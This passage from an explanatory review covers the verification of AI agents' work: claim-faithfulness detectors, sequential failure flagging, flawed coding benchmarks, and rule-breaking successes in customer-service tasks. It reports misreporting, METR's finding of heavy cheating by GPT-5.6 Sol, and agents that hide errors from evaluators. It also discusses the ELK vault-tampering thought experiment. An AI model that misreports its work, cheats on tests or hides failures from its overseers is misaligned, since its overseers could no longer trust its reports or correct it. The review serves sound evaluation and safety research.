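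FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra, which receives the report and the record of the work up to that point. It picks out the statements that it can check and looks for four kinds of error:

- misreporting what the agent did or saw
- crediting work or results to the wrong file, version or source
- overstating what the work achieved
- giving an unsupported technical explanation.

The method gives a verdict on each statement, along with the relevant evidence and the reasons for it. Yang and colleagues compared it with a baseline in which the same model received the same material and was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 human-labeled claims from 409 reports.

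| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 (the average of the two F1 scores) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The difference in macro-F1 is about 13 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49. Macro-F1 weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally, and both methods handled faithful claims well, so recall on unfaithful claims shows the practical difference more clearly. The figures imply that about 480 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of them, and the baseline missed about 195.

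In one case, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The code instead loaded more items when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this, and the baseline found nothing clearly wrong. FaithDetector can also be too strict. Another agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked afterwards that the file was there.

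The test doesn't show which part of FaithDetector made the difference. Its list of error types may have helped, and so may requiring it to go through the report claim by claim, which the baseline didn't have to do. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations could share some of the detector's errors, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

### Why the two results differ

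FaithDetector's 93.06 per cent can't be compared directly with the scores behind Advani's seemingly contradictory finding that LLM judges can barely recognise false successes, because AUROC and macro-F1 measure different things. What the researchers tested also differed in three ways.

FaithDetector uses a much newer model than Advani's judges, which were models from 2024 and 2025. In the FaithDetector study, a baseline with no special method reached a macro-F1 of 80.42 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Newer models might do better than Advani's judges on the same trajectories.

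FaithDetector also does a different job from Advani's judges. It checks whether the record it is given supports a statement, whereas they had to decide whether the whole task was complete. A customer-service agent might truthfully report that it issued a refund when the company's rules called for an exchange. The record would support every statement in that report even though the agent had failed the task.

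The third difference, which may matter most, is how the claims were labelled. In Yang and colleagues' study, people labelled the claims by reading the same records that FaithDetector read, and the researchers excluded claims that those records couldn't settle, so a careful reader could decide every remaining case. Advani's labels came from the final state of a database, which the judges never saw directly, so some failures may have left little trace in the record.

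Researchers could separate these explanations by running GPT-6 Astra as a judge on Advani's trajectories. If it still scored near 0.65, the age of the models would not be the main reason. Without that test, FaithDetector's result is good evidence that a model can check statements against a record, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether a task is complete.

### Turning running scores into a decision

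Some verifiers score a trajectory after every step, so an observer can stop an agent that is likely to fail. If the observer stops the agent whenever the score falls below a fixed limit, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, if a successful trajectory's score had an independent 5 per cent chance of falling below the limit at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps would be about 40 per cent.

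Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, present a method that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole trajectory. It can use scores from any verifier. After each step, it calculates how many times more likely the scores so far would be if the agent were going to fail than if it were going to succeed. Neither probability is known, so the method estimates the ratio M from past trajectories with known outcomes:

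**M = ((1 − g) / g) × (b / (1 − b))**

Here g is the estimated probability of success given the scores so far, and b is the share of past trajectories that succeeded. The method flags the trajectory if M ever exceeds a threshold. As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of past trajectories succeeded and the threshold is 8.

| After step | Estimated probability of success (g) | M | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
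| 1 | 0.60 | 1.0 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.5 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.12 | 11.0 | Flag |

M is 1 at step 1 because the scores haven't changed the estimate. By step 4, the scores are 11 times as likely to have come from a failing trajectory as from a successful one.

The method sets the threshold using a separate set of past trajectories that succeeded. It finds the highest value that M reached in each one and chooses a threshold that very few of these peaks exceed. The user chooses a limit α on the false-alarm rate, and a small limit δ on the probability that the true rate exceeds α because the past trajectories were unrepresentative. If α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. At these settings, the threshold for 100 successful trajectories is the third-highest peak, and with fewer than 49 the method never flags anything.

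Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. The table shows the results with a false-alarm limit of 40 per cent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score with a fixed limit | 60% | 84% |
| The ratio M with a theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a threshold from past trajectories | 12% | 36% |
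| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The theoretical threshold would need no past trajectories if M were exact, but errors in estimating M took it slightly over the limit. Two methods stayed within the limit, and E-valuator caught more failures than the other.

On one set of mathematics problems, stopping agents early with E-valuator used 84 per cent of the usual amount of text, but the share of problems solved fell from 57 to 49 per cent because some of the stopped agents would have succeeded. The other methods Sadhuka and colleagues report for this comparison needed more than 98 per cent of the text to solve the same share.

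The guarantee holds only if new trajectories resemble the past ones and the past outcomes are labelled correctly. If a developer updates the agent or gives it a different kind of task, the observer needs new examples. If the verifier gives successful and failed trajectories the same scores, as some of Advani's judges nearly did, E-valuator will keep false alarms within the limit but catch hardly any failures.

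A limit on false alarms protects agents that are doing well, but someone checking completion claims may worry more about accepting failed work. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that the same method can limit that error if the observer swaps the roles of success and failure. The observer would then accept a result only when its scores were much more likely to have come from a success than from a failure, and would need past failures to set the threshold.

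## What does a passed check leave unproved?

A verifier can read its evidence correctly and still approve work that isn't what the principal wanted. The check may test for something other than the task, the agent may have broken rules while reaching the right result, or the evidence may leave out the part of the world that matters.

### Tests that don't match the task

Automatic tests of code seem to be the most objective kind of check. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives an agent the description of a real problem in an open-source Python project and the code from before the developers fixed it. The agent's solution has to pass every test in two sets that the agent doesn't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other already passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, so it detects damage to other features.

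Some of these tests were unreliable, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems. The 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

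| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the solution that the task doesn't require | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the developers' original change fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

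The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, and overly strict tests are likely to be found among those. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the full 500, but the audit didn't examine 362 of the 500. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad work, since a model would usually pass problems with such tests.

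A model can also pass a check because it remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled that parameter from a later version of the software in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro.

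OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later the same year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4 per cent of the full set). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the full set is broken, though neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed.

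This audit looked for tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix through. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. People may easily overlook such faults in ordinary use because they tend to investigate failures more than passes.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that top score, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. Those passes may include correct solutions that happened to satisfy a strict test and incomplete work that passed a lenient one.

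Strict and lenient tests undermine different conclusions. Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of its tasks correctly.

| Test | Pass rate | P(completed) after a pass | P(completed) after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects 30% of correct work | 42% | 100% | 31% |
| Accepts 30% of incorrect work | 72% | 83% | 0% |

A test that is too strict can fail an agent that succeeded, but its passes are still conclusive. A pass is less trustworthy only when the test is too lenient. Most of the faults OpenAI found were cases of excessive strictness, so they explain undeserved failures better than undeserved passes.

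### Right results reached by breaking the rules

Checking only the goal condition doesn't show how the agent met it, which many principals also care about. For example, an airline may want its agent to give a refund only after confirming that the ticket qualifies, but the database can look the same whether or not the agent confirmed it.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents pass a check while breaking rules of this kind. They used tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks similar to those in Advani's study, and ran three agents four times on each task. A pass counted as a "corrupt success" if the agent failed to meet any of these conditions:

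- Its actions followed the company's policy.
- What it told the customer about the policy was true.
- It did what it said it had done.
- It correctly reported the data it had looked up, such as prices and dates.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions or explained why it couldn't.

GPT-5 acted as the judge, with access to the policy, the expected result and the whole conversation.

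| Domain | Agent | Passed the benchmark's check | Also met all six conditions | Share of passes that broke a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 did better than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's own check but worse once the conditions applied. Consistency fell even more. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58 per cent of the retail tasks, but it passed all four and met every condition on only 24 per cent, the highest share for any agent in either domain.

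The agents broke different rules. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy didn't allow. It also repeatedly agreed to do something, got the customer's confirmation, and then didn't do it. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly misstated the policy, while Mistral-Large-3 miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. A customer could therefore leave with false information even though the database was correct.

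Cao, Driouich and Thomas manually reviewed all 131 airline-task cases that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 93.8 to 95.2 per cent of them, depending on the agent. Some false alarms came from wording, as when the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. The review covered only flagged cases, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

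The percentages also treat every violation as equally serious. Misstating a rule disqualifies a pass just as an unauthorised refund does, even if the misstatement made no difference to the customer. The researchers suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Without that weighting, the percentages measure how often something went wrong in a task that passed, and the company would probably want to reverse only some of those passes.

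A few passes were accidental. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out, and the benchmark recorded a success.

### One model with three scores

An evaluator who detects rule-breaking still has to decide how to count it, and that decision can change a result more than twentyfold. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

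METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
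|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, solves it properly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. When the cheating occurs on the longest tasks, this choice has a large effect on the estimated time horizon.

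METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the question is whether the model did the task it was set, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

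METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models. According to Transformer, the first figure alone would place GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The last figure is more than 20 times as high as the first.

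All three scores also depend on METR noticing the cheating, since an undetected case counts as a success under every rule. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that more serious problems would have been noticed too. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is therefore hard to interpret without independent evidence of how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches.

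METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Training on what the evaluator can see

An evaluator may also approve a result because part of it is out of sight. In 2017, people judging a simulated robot hand thought it had grasped an object when it hadn't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions the hand as an example of evaluators misinterpreting what they observe, and analyses what happens when developers train an agent on such judgements.

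Their analysis concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares pairs of attempts, a program infers a reward function from the person's choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. In the model, the evaluator doesn't see the full sequence of events s, only some observations o. The evaluator then judges the attempt by its expected value:

**apparent value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)**

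B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to s after seeing o, and G(s) is the true value of s to them. The sum covers every sequence the evaluator considers possible. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximise apparent value rather than true value.

In one example, an agent installs a driver for a graphics card and can then try to install a second program, which works half the time. The evaluator reads only a log, and the agent can choose whether errors appear in it. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that the second installation failed without a record.

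| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| The second failed and the log recorded it | One success and an error | −4 | −4 |
| The second failed and the log didn't record it | One success | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | −2 |

The last two rows produce the same log, so they have the same apparent value, 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. If an agent tries the second installation and logs any errors, its true and apparent averages are both 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. If it leaves errors out of the log, its true average falls to 3, but its apparent average rises to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training therefore favours the agent that leaves errors out, although the evaluator would prefer the one that logs them.

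Lang and colleagues describe an agent's behavior as deceptive inflation when it looks better to the evaluator than the alternative and the evaluator overestimates it by more than they would the alternative. The agent doesn't have to intend to mislead, because training selects for whatever gets the higher rating.

A more suspicious evaluator can prevent this. In the example, logging errors looks better once the evaluator is more than five sixths sure that a missing entry means an unrecorded failure. But suspicion can also distort training. Suppose the second installation works only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a missing entry hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values this at −4.4. Trying the second installation and logging the result is worth only −2.5, but the evaluator values it correctly,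 so training favours it. The agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show the evaluator that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

One of these two problems provably occurs when three conditions hold: each state always produces the same observation, the agent that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best agent doesn't look best. The result depends on the evaluator not knowing how the agent behaves. An evaluator who knew that this agent always left errors out of the log would read a missing entry as a failure and correctly value the agent at 3.

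Developers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by modelling it in the program that infers the reward. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four situations where standard RLHF had trained the wrong behaviour. The correction led to the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the example with even odds because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have recorded an error. Developers therefore can't infer from the evaluator's choices how much the evaluator values each kind of success separately. A reward function that greatly favours success with error logging turned off would still fit all the feedback. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one can change which behaviour is best.

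The correction also requires developers to know what the evaluator would believe after every possible observation, which differs from person to person. These examples are deliberately simple, but Lang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which training with evaluators who saw too little or had too little time produced deceptive behaviour. Their own model leaves out agents that describe their results to the evaluator, so it doesn't cover what happens when an agent falsely claims to have finished.

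### The diamond in the vault

In the installation example, a complete log would show what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which better records might not be enough. An AI system operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. Part of the system predicts what a vault camera will show if the system takes a particular series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

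Many plans for keeping a diamond safe in a vault are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge the plans by video from a camera. The goal is for the diamond to be in the vault, but the check is whether the camera will show a diamond there. Some plans could pass the check without achieving the goal, for example if the stone in the vault is a fake or the camera no longer shows what is in the room. If two plans lead to identical videos, the video provides no evidence about which of them keeps the diamond safe.

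Christiano and colleagues think installing more sensors is worthwhile, but they don't want to rely on it. Suppose that when the diamond is missing, each of two cameras has a 1 per cent chance of showing it anyway. Both will be wrong in 1 of 10,000 such cases if their errors are independent, but in 1 of 100 if they always go wrong together. The system chooses plans by what all its sensors will show, so there is less reason to expect their errors to be independent. Christiano and colleagues also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

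A sensor that the system doesn't know about would be a better test, as long as the system never finds out about it. Opening the vault to examine the stone would be better still, but that comes too late for someone who has to choose a plan in advance.

Developers could also refuse to build systems that choose plans people can't understand. This would avoid the problem, but Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems could be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build them anyway.

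Their preferred approach is to ask the system. A system that correctly predicts what a camera will show after someone tampers with it must in some sense represent the tampering. Developers could add a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. But two different components would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" would report what the system has worked out about the vault, while a "human simulator" would work out what a person would conclude from the video.

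| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the video makes this obvious | No | No |
| The diamond is gone but the video looks normal | No | Yes |

The training cases include only the first two situations, so perfect answers there don't show which component the developers have. Developers can't reliably add cases of the third, because people would label them wrongly. Any wrong labels that got into the training data would favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

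One objection is that training might well produce the direct translator, since the system already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible and don't claim to know which component training would produce. They reject the method because it could fail. Someone satisfied with a method that usually works may therefore find the thought experiment less troubling than they do.

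Another objection is that their analysis is too simple because it treats both the system and the person as reasoning with a tidy network of probabilities, which no real system does. They reply that a reliable method should at least work in simple cases, and that a messier system would probably be harder to question.

The system may also describe the world in different terms than a person would. It might record what occupies each point in space and have nothing that corresponds directly to "the diamond is in the vault". *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies learning to translate between the two descriptions as the core difficulty.

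According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, there is no sure way to recover what a system knows when people don't know it themselves, and the most common approach in practice is some form of asking the model what it thinks. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on this problem within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why it is hard. Lang and colleagues described it as unsolved in 2024.
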